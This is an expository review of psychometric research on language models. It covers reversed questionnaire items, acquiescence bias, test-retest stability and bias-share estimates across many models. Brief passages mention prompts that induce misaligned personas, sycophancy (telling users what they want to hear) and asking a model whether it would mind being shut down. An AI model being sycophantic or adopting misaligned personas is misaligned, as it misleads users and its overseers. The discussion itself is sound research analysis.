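The two main ways to reverse "I am happy" are to negate it ("I am not happy") and to use an antonym ("I am sad"). Negation is more common, accounting for 81% of the reversed items in an analysis of nearly 2,000 questionnaire items cited by van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013) in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*.

The measurement model assumes that agreeing with a reverse item is equivalent to disagreeing with the forward one, but this holds for few pairs of words. "Alive" and "dead" are contradictories, so one of them must apply, whereas "tall" and "short" are contraries, so nobody is both but many people are neither. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* describes research by Chester Kam and colleagues, who asked people about their height. People of average height sensibly disagree with both "I am tall" and "I am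 short", and agree with both "I am not tall" and "I am not short".

The table shows what the formulas make of one such person, counting disagreement as 2 and agreement as 4 on a five-point scale.

| Forward item | Reverse item | F | R | θ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am tall | I am short | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| I am not short | I am not tall | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| I am tall | I am not tall | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
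| I am not short | I am short | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The same person can answer four sets of items honestly and consistently, yet be scored as a no-sayer on one, a yes-sayer on another, shorter than average on a third and taller than average on the fourth. Antonyms give the correct θ but show a response bias that isn't there. Simple negations show no bias, but they shift θ in a direction that depends on the original wording, because "I am not tall" covers everyone of average height or below and adds no information beyond "I am tall".

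Language models can have another reason to reject both halves of a pair. A model that describes itself as having no feelings should disagree with both "I am often anxious" and "I am usually calm". The formulas would give it a negative b and an emotional stability score at the midpoint. Neither result describes the model correctly, because it is denying that the scale applies to it.

A researcher can check for this by measuring b on items unrelated to the trait. In *Reversed Item Bias*, Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert gave people 48 statements chosen at random from existing questionnaires, such as "Fashion is irrelevant", and used the average answer as an index of agreement. A general habit of disagreeing should lower this index, but a specific denial of feelings should not.

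### The dispute over reversed items

Psychologists have argued for decades about reversed items, mostly about their drawbacks, but the problem these items are meant to solve is well established. In papers from 1942 to 1950, Lee Cronbach showed that people have stable habits of answering that depend on the form of a test. Messick explains that a student who guesses "true" whenever in doubt gets the true statements in an exam right without knowing anything, so the false statements better separate strong students from weak ones. Such habits affect answers mainly when people are unsure. In 1950, Cronbach recommended changing the format, giving clearer instructions, or correcting scores for the habit.

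Reversed items also complicated the analysis of Rosenberg's self-esteem scale, which mixes positive and negative statements. Factor analysis, which finds groups of items that vary together, repeatedly produced two groups where the theory had one trait. Marsh (1996), in *Positive and Negative Global Self-Esteem*, asked whether these were two real kinds of self-esteem or a product of the wording. His evidence pointed to the negative wording, but it came from children who answered a seven-item version. Dunbar, Ford and colleagues (2000), in *Question Wording Effects in the Assessment of Global Self-Esteem*, therefore tried to replicate the analysis in two samples of adults with the full ten items. Marsh had earlier found that children answered more consistently in higher school grades, and that among fifth-graders the wording effect was related to reading achievement. Later, Marsh, Scalas and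 Nagengast still saw no clear agreement on which model of the scale was right.

Zhang, Noor and Savalei (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Reverse Worded Items on the Factor Structure*, found that both the number of reversed items and the type of reversal changed the factor structure of an 18-item scale. They tested versions that ranged from no reversed items to all reversed, using either negations or polar opposites. Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters, in *Misresponse to survey questions*, treat mistakes about reversals, negations and opposites as three separate problems.

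Van Sonderen and colleagues make the most thorough case for dropping reversed items. They argue that balancing can't prevent acquiescence, because someone who agrees with everything will agree with the reversed items too. A fatigue scale with no reversed items gives a tired person with this habit roughly the right score, but a balanced scale gives a score that is too low.

This contradicts the measurement model, in which a balanced score is right for everyone. In the model, the habit of agreeing adds a bias to the answer the respondent would have given anyway, whereas van Sonderen and colleagues argue that it replaces that answer. Suppose two people, one tired (θ = 4.2) and one rested (θ = 1.8), each answer half the items honestly and automatically give a 5 to the rest.

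| | True θ | All-forward score | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired | 4.2 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Rested | 1.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Balancing raises the tired person's error from 0.4 to 0.6 and cuts the rested person's from 1.6 to 0.6, so van Sonderen and colleagues are right that it makes some people's scores less accurate. But the formulas also give both people a b of 1.0, which is a reason to distrust their scores. With an all-forward scale, the researcher would have no such warning. Van Sonderen and colleagues concede that reversal may at best detect acquiescence, but they add that inattention and confusion can produce the same pattern.

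The data came from 700 Dutch patients with inflammatory bowel disease, who completed a questionnaire with ten items about fatigue and ten about fitness. If reversed wording did no harm, answers to opposites such as "I think I do a lot in a day" and "I think I do very little in a day" should agree better than answers to items that share a direction but differ in content. They did not consistently do so. On average, 5.4% of patients gave answers at least three points apart on a pair of opposites (after reverse-scoring one item), compared with 5.0% on a pair with a shared direction.

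That is a small difference, and the same data suggest there was little bias to remove. The average correlation between items was .46 for fitness, .49 for fatigue and .47 for all twenty together. If the patients had differed much in their tendency to agree, mixing the two kinds of item would have lowered the average sharply, as it did in the example with alpha. Under the measurement model, bias accounts for about half a percent of the variance in a typical item, and no more than 5% on any of the five subscales. The study is good evidence that people who know how tired they are don't need a balanced scale, but it can't show how well balancing works where bias is large.

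Weijters and colleagues tested 306 British adults on self-esteem and 595 Americans on optimism. Inconsistency between regular and reversed items accounted for 9% of the variance in answers in the British sample and 8% in the American one. The general tendency to agree explained only a little of this. In the British sample, inconsistency was greatest when several items in one direction came before the reversed ones, and least when unrelated items separated them. This suggests that people had stopped reading closely, although a direct check of attention in the American sample didn't confirm that the order mattered. Earlier items can affect a language model's later answers in this way only if the items share a context.

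Despite these costs, many specialists keep reversed items. *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys* (Weijters and Baumgartner, 2012) recommends using them with caution. One reason is that reversed items cover more of the trait. A person who disagrees with "I am the life of the party" may be shy or average, and a reversed item helps to tell which. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* adds that removing reversed items only hides the effects of wording, since the wording of forward items affects answers too. *Measuring single constructs by single items* argues that researchers need balanced items to measure acquiescence (indiscriminate agreement) at all, although balancing would remove it completely only under improbable assumptions.

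The guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* advise using reversed items sparingly. This is a poor compromise if the aim is an unbiased score, because a scale with two reversed items in ten still keeps 60% of the bias and risks confusing its respondents. Weijters and colleagues also advise against placing a few reversed items among many regular ones, because respondents are likely to overlook the reversed ones.

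Another option is to reduce the bias by simplifying the items. Rammstedt, Roemer and Lechner (2023), in *Do simpler item wording and response scales reduce acquiescence in personality inventories?*, simplified the wording of a 60-item inventory in an experiment with almost 6,000 people. Simpler items reduced the variance due to acquiescence, especially among less educated respondents, while removing the midpoint from the answer scale made no difference. The effect of wording fits Cronbach's observation that people tend to agree when they are unsure, which is a reason to expect more bias when a language model has to rate its behaviour in situations it doesn't encounter, such as parties.

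Several of the problems with balanced wording in humans arise because one person reads both kinds of item in a row. People get tired, skim, or resent being asked the same thing twice. A language model that sees each item in a fresh context has no earlier items to react to, though it can still misread a "not". A researcher can therefore give it every statement in its original form, as a negation and as an antonym, and check whether the three versions lead to the same θ and b.

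## Studies that repeat the same questionnaire

Researchers can also repeat a questionnaire without changing its wording. Studies that do this with language models have found different levels of stability in the answers, and much of the difference comes from how the studies were designed. Some repeat an identical prompt, while others shuffle the questions or hold a conversation first, and their statistics measure different things.

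### Two testings, five days apart

The earliest studies reported that scores varied little from run to run, but they didn't calculate a coefficient that could be judged by psychologists' usual standards. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024) tried to provide one in *Personality testing of large language models*. They tested GPT-3 on 9 and 14 December 2022. After a reviewer asked for more models, they tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama 3 and Mixtral on 24 and 29 June 2024. They prompted each model to pretend to be a human. The questionnaires produced 21 scale scores, covering the Big Five traits, the six-trait HEXACO model, self-consciousness, impression management, political orientation and "dark" traits such as Machiavellianism.

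Bodroža and colleagues tested language models twice on 21 scales. They counted a scale as stable if the intraclass correlation (ICC) for the average of the two testings was at least .50 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Llama 3 met this criterion on 17 scales, GPT-4o on 16, GPT-3.5 on 14, GPT-4 on 6 and Gemini on 5. They conclude that the scores have limited stability, which depends on the model and the questionnaire.

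Bodroža and colleagues calculated these coefficients separately for each model, treating the items of a scale as the respondents. A high ICC here means that the items a model rated highest on the first occasion were also the ones it rated highest on the second, but it doesn't show whether the scale score stayed the same. The table lists some of the ICCs for a single testing alongside the change in the scale score, calculated from the published standard deviations of the two scores.

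| Model and scale | Items | Change in score | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, conscientiousness (Big Five) | 12 | 0.00 | .00 |
| GPT-4, altruism | 4 | 0.25 | .00 |
| GPT-4, emotionality (HEXACO) | 16 | 1.56 | .00 |
| Gemini, Machiavellianism | 9 | 0.00 | .90 |
| Llama 3, Machiavellianism | 9 | 0.89 | .88 |

GPT-4 scored 3.67 for conscientiousness both times because the changes in its individual answers cancelled out. On altruism, it chose the top option for all four items on one occasion and for three of them on the other. Its answers were nearly the same, but the ICC is zero because identical answers to every item leave no differences between items to repeat. Llama 3 had a high ICC even though its score moved by almost a full point. Bodroža and colleagues describe their ICC as a measure of absolute agreement, but the confidence intervals they give for the 2024 models are for the consistency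 form, which ignores a shift shared by all the items.

The low coefficients are therefore poor evidence of unstable scores, although some scores were unstable. GPT-4's emotionality score moved by 1.56 points on a five-point scale, about two and a half times the standard deviation among humans. Two runs per model are too few to show whether a change that large is common. The five days between runs probably mattered little, since Bodroža and colleagues report that the developers made no updates in that time.

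### Whether models are less stable than people

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, compared how consistently people and models answer a repeated personality questionnaire. People completed it twice, two weeks apart, and the correlation between their two sets of scores served as the benchmark. Each model completed it several times independently with a fixed prompt, because Wang and colleagues reasoned that a two-week gap would control neither the prompt nor the randomness of sampling. They concluded that models' scores vary significantly more than people's, and proposed that a model's personality depends on its input and is not a fixed property.

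The conclusion is about variability, but the human benchmark is a correlation, which also depends on how much people differ from each other. A researcher can convert it into a spread like the models', because the typical error in one person's score is

SD(E) = SD(X) · √(1 − r)

where SD(X) is the standard deviation of scores across people and r is the test-retest correlation. Bodroža and colleagues cite a standard deviation of 0.80 for human extraversion. With a retest correlation of .75, the typical error would be 0.40. A model whose runs had a standard deviation of 0.30 would then be steadier than the typical person, even though .75 is a respectable correlation for a personality scale.

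The conditions also favoured the people, who could remember some of their earlier answers after two weeks, while the model's runs were independent. The spread of a model's scores also depends on the temperature, so an experimenter could make the same model look more or less stable than people by changing it. Models may well be less stable than people, but showing this would require comparing within-respondent spread at the settings users encounter.

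### Changing the order, the wording and the context

The largest repetition study, *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026), collected over two million responses from 25 open models with between 1 billion and 685 billion parameters (the numerical weights set during training). The researchers used a 44-item Big Five inventory and a 27-item measure of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Each model answered the questions in 250 random orders, and a separate experiment used 100 paraphrases of every question. Except in the tests of reasoning, the researchers set the temperature to zero to remove the randomness of sampling, so the variation comes almost entirely from the order and wording of the questions.

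Reordering the questions alone changed the answers. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale, which Tosato and colleagues call substantial instability. A model that answers 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the other 10% has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3 on that question. Variation of that size would matter in a study that relied on single answers, but it hardly amounts to a change of personality. The study also had no human group answer the same shuffled questions, so it can't show that people would answer more consistently.

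Question order could affect the answers only because the models could see the earlier questions and their own answers. To test the effect of this running context, Tosato and colleagues therefore paraphrased the questions instead of reordering them. When they could see their earlier answers, the 19 models below 50 billion parameters gave much more variable answers and the four larger ones gave less variable answers. One plausible explanation is that earlier answers help large models stay consistent but distract small ones.

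Large models were also more consistent overall. Bodroža and colleagues had suggested the reverse, that Llama 3 and GPT-4o might be stable because they have fewer parameters, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of GPT-4o, so the evidence from open models of known size is better. Tosato and colleagues caution that larger models also give more extreme scores, and a model that already scores near the end of a scale has less room to vary. Paraphrasing produced more variation than reordering in the four larger models, with no significant difference in the smaller ones.

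Tosato and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire's items to suit language models, replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. The models' answers varied about as much as before. This is decent evidence that items about human life are not the main cause of the variation, although nobody has validated the rewritten items.

More surprisingly, letting a model reason before answering generally made its answers vary more between runs, and in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models the variation grew with the amount of reasoning. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model produces different justifications in different runs and then answers accordingly. Their measurements of token probabilities fit this account, because in most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen models, reasoning made the answer more certain within a run even as answers diverged between runs. A researcher who lets a model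 reason once and then reads the probabilities of the final answer would therefore underestimate how much its answers vary between runs. These experiments ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some of the extra variation may come from sampling a long text instead of a single digit.

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack "the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency". This goes well beyond their data, because they measured only self-reports, and part of the instability comes from a format that researchers can avoid. They also propose that inconsistency could be a warning sign of misalignment, because prompts meant to induce misaligned personas tended to increase it. The clearest increase came from a persona with schizophrenia, written from the psychiatric diagnostic criteria. These include disorganised speech, so erratic answers may be part of the role.

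Some studies that keep the context fixed report far more stability. *PTCBENCH* (2026) ran five independent trials under neutral conditions, found minimal variance and inferred that models have a stable "native personality". When the experimenters then described different locations and events, scores shifted moderately for plain models, but AutoGen, a system that coordinates several agents, lost nearly 20 points of conscientiousness in several locations. Five matching runs are therefore good evidence of stability only under the prompt used.

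### How noisy items can make a steady scale

A model's answers can vary even when the prompt is identical. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, with a fresh context for every item and a temperature of 1. Three items from two anxiety questionnaires happened to appear twice with the same prompt, which provided a small retest. In the 139 cases where a model gave a valid answer both times, the two answers were identical 70.5% of the time, and their correlation was .55.

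The 70.5% agreement is weaker evidence of stable differences between models than the correlation of .55, even though it sounds better. If 80% of models chose the lowest option on each occasion and the rest chose the next one up, two unrelated sets of answers would still match 68% of the time. The correlation removes this chance agreement because it counts only differences between models that recur.

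Plisiecki and colleagues also found 35 items that appeared in two different questionnaires with the same answer scale. When they averaged each model's answers over all 35, the correlation between the two sets of averages was .915. Psychologists have a standard way of working out how much such averaging should help, the Spearman-Brown formula. If one measurement has a reliability of r, the average of k equivalent measurements has a reliability of

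R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

This is the same algebra as the formula for alpha, and the figures in Bodroža and colleagues' tables follow it. For political orientation, GPT-4 has an ICC of .75 for a single testing and .86 for the average of two, which matches the formula. The study's pass mark of .50 for the average corresponds to only .33 for a single testing.

With r = .55 and k = 35, the formula predicts a reliability of .98, higher than the .915 that Plisiecki and colleagues observed. The likely reason is that the items are not equivalent. Suppose instead that each item has a retest correlation of r, that the errors are independent, and that two different items correlate at c on average. The retest correlation of the averaged score is then

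R = (r + (k − 1)·c) / (1 + (k − 1)·c)

If c equals r, this reduces to the Spearman-Brown formula. If c is zero, R equals r however many items the scale has, because averaging unrelated items shrinks the stable differences between models as fast as it shrinks the noise.

With 35 items and r = .55, a small correlation between items (c of about .13) is enough to produce .915. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the .55 comes from three anxiety items and the .915 from a different set. Most of the 35 items probably belong to two overlapping copies of one questionnaire about mental imagery and inner speech, which share 33 items. A model would score low on most of them both times if it reported no mental images or inner voice, or if it tended to choose low numbers. Either pattern could produce the small correlation required.

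A model's single answer to a questionnaire item is weak evidence. A welfare researcher who asks once whether a model would mind being shut down gets one sample of an answer that varies from one asking to the next. Repeating the question in fresh contexts would give a reliable estimate of the model's average answer, and asking related questions would show whether that answer belongs to a broader pattern.

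### Why assigned personas raise the coefficient

Some of the highest coefficients in the literature come from models that answer as other people. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) gave three models six facts, such as age, education and party identification, about each of 340 real participants in an American survey. They had the models predict each person's answers to two questions about vaccines, and repeated every prediction ten times at a temperature of 0.2.

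Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha, measured agreement between runs. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had alphas between .970 and .984. GPT-5.4-mini had an alpha of .769 for confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety and .600 for whether vaccines are safe. Intraclass correlations showed the same pattern.

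The low temperature helps to produce such figures. In the earlier example, where a model gives its most likely option a probability of 50%, a temperature of 0.2 raises that probability to 99%. But all three models ran at this temperature, so it can't explain why GPT-5.4-mini did so much worse.

The more important factor is how far apart each model placed the 340 people. On vaccine safety, the variance of GPT-5.4-mini's predictions in a single run was 0.27 times that of the real answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ratio was 1.64, based on its most common answer for each person. If Krippendorff's alpha is read as an ICC, noise accounts for 40% of GPT-5.4-mini's variance and 3% of Claude's, or 0.11 and 0.05 times the variance of the real answers. GPT-5.4-mini's noise variance was therefore only about twice Claude's. With the same noise but Claude's spread between people, GPT-5.4-mini's alpha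 would have been about .94 instead of .60.

The same thing happens whenever a researcher assigns personas. Telling a model to answer as a strong Democrat in one prompt and a strong Republican in another creates variance between respondents, and more extreme personas create more of it. This raises the coefficient even though no single answer has become more repeatable. Because the differences between respondents came from the prompt, the coefficient is not evidence about how the model describes itself.

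### Drift, and steady answers that are wrong

Repeating a questionnaire in separate runs shows random variation in the answers but misses changes that build up within a conversation. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a standard questionnaire on eating disorders. Their answers were steady over 50 independent runs, and in 30% of the combinations of item and condition, the model gave the same answer every time. But over a neutral conversation of nine exchanges with the simulated patient, scores rose in four of the five models tested.

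A model's behaviour can also drift without a matching change in its self-reports, so repeating a questionnaire can miss the drift. *Stable Personas* (2026) measured assigned personas both by questionnaire and through observer ratings of the conversation. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns, the self-reported scores of the most intense personas rose by only 0.20 points on average, while the observer ratings fell by between 2.7 and 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the persona. The models still answered the questionnaire as their personas would, but showed less of the persona in what they wrote.

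The topic of a preceding conversation also affects the answers. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), models played fictional characters and real people, discussed various subjects, and then completed a questionnaire about personal values. The experimenters checked whether the characters ranked in the same order on each value after different conversations. Every model was less stable than humans by this measure, even though the comparison favoured the models. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since.

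Steady answers can still be wrong, and repeating the questionnaire more times doesn't correct them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its predictions about vaccine safety almost perfectly, but it predicted that 34% of the survey participants would deny that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did. The simulated patients' scores were also steady but higher than the published scores of the cases they were based on. In both studies, the experimenters could see the error because they had real people's answers to compare with, but no such comparison is available for a model's answers about itself.

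For self-reports, the main danger is a bias that is as stable across runs as a trait would be. Only the random error changes from run to run, so a test-retest coefficient counts the directional bias b as part of the true score. In the earlier example of two ten-item scales, the all-forward scale would therefore have a higher retest correlation than the balanced one (.94 against .71), even though the balanced scale measures the trait much better.

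## Studies that reverse the items or the answer options

Reversing the items or the answer options can reveal a bias that stays the same from run to run, which repeating the questionnaire can't. If a researcher reverses the meaning of an item, a respondent with a definite view has to change its answer. The answer should stay the same if the researcher keeps the item and reverses only the order of the options. A model that says "yes" to everything fails the first test and passes the second, and a model that always picks the last option fails both.

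Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, collected 693 questions from 39 psychological instruments and asked 17 models whether they agreed with each statement, yes or no. They reversed the statements, both by inserting a word such as "not" and by rephrasing them without one, and separately swapped the order of "yes" and "no". Most of the models often failed to change their answer when the meaning changed.

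*CAPE* (2025) found that models answered consistently on 38 pairs of items with similar meanings, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", but less consistently on 73 pairs with opposing meanings, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". A directional bias would produce both results, because it pushes both answers in a pair the same way, whether or not they should match. Neither study estimated how much of the difference between models such a bias explains.

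### Trait and bias in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues made that estimate by comparing their 56 models with 20,993 people who had taken the same 300-item personality inventory. Forty-six of the models were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary: three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini and one Grok. The researchers presented each item in a fresh context, set the temperature to zero, and used a system message to instruct the model to act as a respondent and reply only with a permitted answer.

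For each trait, they correlated the respondents' average answers to the forward-keyed items with their raw averages on the reverse-keyed items.

| Trait | Correlation across models | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | −.82 |

People who agreed more with the forward items agreed less with the reverse ones, as expected if they differ in the trait, but models that agreed more with one kind of item also agreed more with the other. If ρ is the correlation between agreement with the two kinds of item, the bias share is (1 + ρ)/2, which is 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. Excluding the five models that gave the same number to all 300 items lowers the models' shares only to 78–87%.

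The study also used 24 instruments that measure willingness to take risks, which Frey and colleagues had earlier given to 1,507 people. Some are questionnaires and some are tasks, such as choosing between two gambles. In a gambling task, an item's keying depends on which label the risky gamble has. If the risky gamble is option A in some problems and option B in others, a respondent who likes risk has to switch letters, unlike one who just likes the letter B.

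The 29 instruments, including the five personality scales, ranged from scales with no reverse-keyed items to fully balanced ones. The share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 among models, and −.41 among people, with how strongly the items correlated with each other. On scales worded almost entirely in one direction, the models' items correlated at .61 on average and Cronbach's alpha reached .85 to .96. On balanced scales, the average correlation fell to about zero, and on one task alpha was −.52. People's answers were less consistent than the models' on one-directional scales and more consistent on balanced ones.

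A large bias makes a steep fall almost inevitable. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, on a long scale the bias contributes only (1 − 2p)² of its variance to the average covariance between items, so reversing a quarter of the items removes three quarters of the contribution. The −.95 shows that the same thing happens with risk questionnaires and gambling tasks, but for this reason it does not independently confirm the personality result.

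Meyer and colleagues then scored each model twice on 14 instruments, once from the forward items alone and once from the reverse items alone. The bias is half the gap between the two scores. It averaged 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones, and was larger on risk instruments (0.51) than on personality scales (0.30). Someone could make a model look more or less cautious by choosing which items to use.

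The corresponding human figure, 0.09, makes the models look worse than they should. It describes an average person, so one individual's tendency to agree cancels out another's tendency to disagree. Meyer and colleagues prefer this benchmark because averaging removes noise, but it also removes real individual bias. When they compared the models with the median individual instead, the typical proprietary model's bias was about the same size as the human bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness, about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and in between on neuroticism.

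Bigger open models were only slightly less biased. The size of the bias correlated weakly with the logarithm of the parameter count (−.14 to −.25), and none of the five correlations was statistically significant. Proprietary models were significantly less biased than open ones on agreeableness and neuroticism, though ten models are too few to support firm conclusions about the group.

Several checks make it unlikely that the prompting method caused the results. The researchers varied whether they gave the model the earlier items, whether they used its generated answer or its token probabilities, and whether they listed the options in the usual or reverse order. In further runs, they gave the models a real participant's earlier answers. Across all ten conditions, the correlation between keying and consistency stayed between −.83 and −.95. Results were nearly the same for models above and below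 7.5 billion parameters. Dropping the reverse items that contain a negation changed the correlations on the personality scales by no more than .08. The researchers tested the proprietary models only in the standard condition, so the checks mostly concern open models.

### Whether the profiles are artefacts

Meyer and colleagues conclude that the apparent profiles are artefacts of the questionnaire, not properties of the models. Their argument is very strong for scales whose items are all worded in one direction. It is weaker for balanced scales, because a balanced score can still be meaningful when bias accounts for a large share of the variation in answers.

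Suppose that bias accounts for 50% of the variance in a typical answer, the trait for 10% and error for 40%. Bias then makes up 83% of the non-error variance, and the items on a balanced 60-item scale correlate at only about .09 on average. But averaging the 60 answers cancels the bias and reduces the error variance to a sixtieth, so the reliability of the scale score is .10/(.10 + .40/60), or .94. The five personality scales in the study have about 60 items each and are close to balanced, so a score from the whole scale could still rank models quite reliably. High reliability wouldn't show whether the ranking reflects a trait or a learned sense of which answers sound good.

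The bias share also depends on how much the models differ in the trait. If models had a bias as large as people's, a share of about 85% would mean that they differ from each other about a sixth as much as people do. That is plausible for assistants with similar training and may partly explain the result for the proprietary models. It can't fully explain the result for the open models, because their bias is larger than the human one in absolute terms. The median model in the panel had 7.5 billion parameters, so the panel also includes many models that few people use.

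The temperature setting is a more serious worry. At temperature zero, a slight preference for one number can look like a fixed habit. Suppose a model gives the options 1 to 5 these probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward items | .10 | .15 | .20 | .35 | .20 | 3.40 |
| Reverse items | .20 | .20 | .15 | .35 | .10 | 2.95 |

At temperature zero, the model answers 4 every time, which gives a bias of 1 and a trait score at the midpoint. Averaging its answers, weighted by their probabilities, gives a bias below 0.2 and a trait score of 3.2. Meyer and colleagues reply that effects as large as the ones they found are unlikely to change much with sampling, and their result about keying and consistency held when they used token probabilities. But the bias shares of 81–90% come from each model's single most probable answer, so the shares for sampled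 answers could well be lower.

Another objection is that the items describe human lives, so a model that denies having feelings can seem biased toward disagreement. Meyer and colleagues accept that the items may not be valid for models and that better ones might reveal stable profiles. But denial can't explain the bias in the gambling tasks, which was larger even though the model only had to choose between two options. Meyer and colleagues also acknowledge a flaw in one of these tasks. The position of the risky option depends on whether the gamble involves gains or losses, so a respondent who avoids risk when facing gains and takes it when facing losses would appear to prefer one label.

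The study covers only two domains and no base models. Meyer and colleagues also warn against concluding that models have no dispositions. For evidence that they may have some, they point to Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, who asked ten open models to rate over 100,000 words on qualities such as how emotionally arousing, concrete or moral they are. Each model rated each word five times at a temperature of 1. The analysis splits a rating into four parts:

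rating = what models agree on about the word + the model's general tendency to rate high or low + the model's particular view of that word + noise

The third part, called idiosyncrasy, accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. If models differed only in bias and noise, this share would have been almost zero. A model's idiosyncrasies on one quality were easier to predict from its own ratings on the other qualities than from other models' ratings.

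Models therefore differ in stable ways that a directional bias can't explain. But rating words isn't self-report, and a pattern of ratings across 100,000 words is not a trait like extraversion. The ratings for each quality also came from a single prompt, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the pattern would hold in other contexts or predict behaviour.

Models can also answer reversed items consistently when a prompt gives them a character to play. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) had simulated people rate themselves on 342 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "kind" and "unkind". On a scale where 1 means that the simulated people always endorsed one adjective and rejected the other, 83% of the pairs scored at least .75. Some of the exceptions made sense. For example, the simulated people sometimes accepted both "impressionable" and "unimpressionable",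 taking the first to mean open to learning and the second to mean steadfast. The high scores suggest that models are able to answer opposites consistently, but the bias may show up more when the prompt gives them little information, just as Cronbach found that people rely on habits when they are unsure.

### Yes-sayers and no-sayers

Meyer and colleagues found both positive and negative biases. If post-training had taught all models to be agreeable, nearly all of them would have a positive bias, so the researchers conclude that neither acquiescence nor sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a likely cause. Socially desirable responding is also an unlikely cause, since on balanced scales it changes the trait score instead of the bias. A model's bias keeps its direction and approximate size within an inventory, so it isn't noise, although it carries over less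 well from questionnaires to tasks.

This rules out a single tendency to agree that all models share, but each model may still have its own habit, as people do, or the bias may have several causes. One model may favour the number 4 while another denies anything that sounds human. The weaker agreement between questionnaires and tasks fits such a mixture better than one general habit.

Models split similarly on questions that have correct answers. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether conclusions follow, for instance whether someone who "must be at the party" is probably there. They measured each model's bias as its accuracy when "yes" is correct minus its accuracy when "no" is correct. Fifteen models leaned toward yes and fourteen toward no, with biases from +.84 to −.66. Claude Sonnet 4.6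 leaned slightly toward yes (+.10), while Claude Opus 4.7 (−.25) and GPT-5.4-mini (−.34) leaned toward no. Restriction of range can't produce this result, because they calculated each model's bias separately. But they turned off reasoning where they could, so the models may be less biased in normal use.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the largest study devoted to acquiescence. Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested for it with 176 questions, alongside other biases known from human surveys, and found no consistent pattern. They turned neutral questions into leading ones by adding phrases such as "wouldn't you say" or "don't you agree". Braun objects that a "yes" to such a question is ambiguous. When Hasan and colleagues later replaced "incorrect" or "invalid" in a question with "not correct" or "not valid", Claude Sonnet 4.6's share of yes answers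 rose from 23.5% to 84.5%.

Braun tested GPT-4o, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral Small 24B and two versions of Llama 3 on 7,602 questions about legal texts, from seven tasks in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each question had five versions. In the neutral version of a question about a contract clause, the model chooses between "valid" and "void". The other four are a question about whether the clause is valid and three that begin "Do you agree", "Don't you agree" and "Do you disagree".

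Braun concludes that models are biased toward the word "no" in English, whether it means agreement or disagreement, and that there is no clear pattern in German or Polish. When the neutral English question became a plain yes/no question, "no" was 31% to 203% more common than the equivalent neutral answer had been. "No" was also more common in the "disagree" version for four of the five models.

The "disagree" result depends on an unsuitable comparison. Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second option, such as "void", when the question was neutral. But a "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, which is the first option. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times when the question was neutral, so consistent answers would have included 2,915 noes, but it gave 1,390. By this comparison, all five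 models answered "no" less often than their neutral answers implied.

The "agree" and "disagree" versions also form a balanced pair, so comparing them doesn't require the neutral question. If a model answers based on the content, its shares of "yes" on the two versions should add up to 100%. Half of any excess over 100% is the model's lean toward "yes". The table gives the English results, calculated from Braun's published counts.

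| Model | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" | Lean toward yes, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | +13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | +10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | +14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | +15 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −1 |

Four of the five models lean toward "yes", the opposite of Braun's conclusion. Misreading "disagree" as "agree" could explain this for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma, which answered "yes" to most of the "agree" questions. It can't explain the lean in Mistral and Llama 3.3 70B, because the same mistake would have made them lean toward "no". In Polish all five models lean toward "yes", by 3 to 31 points, and in German the direction varies.

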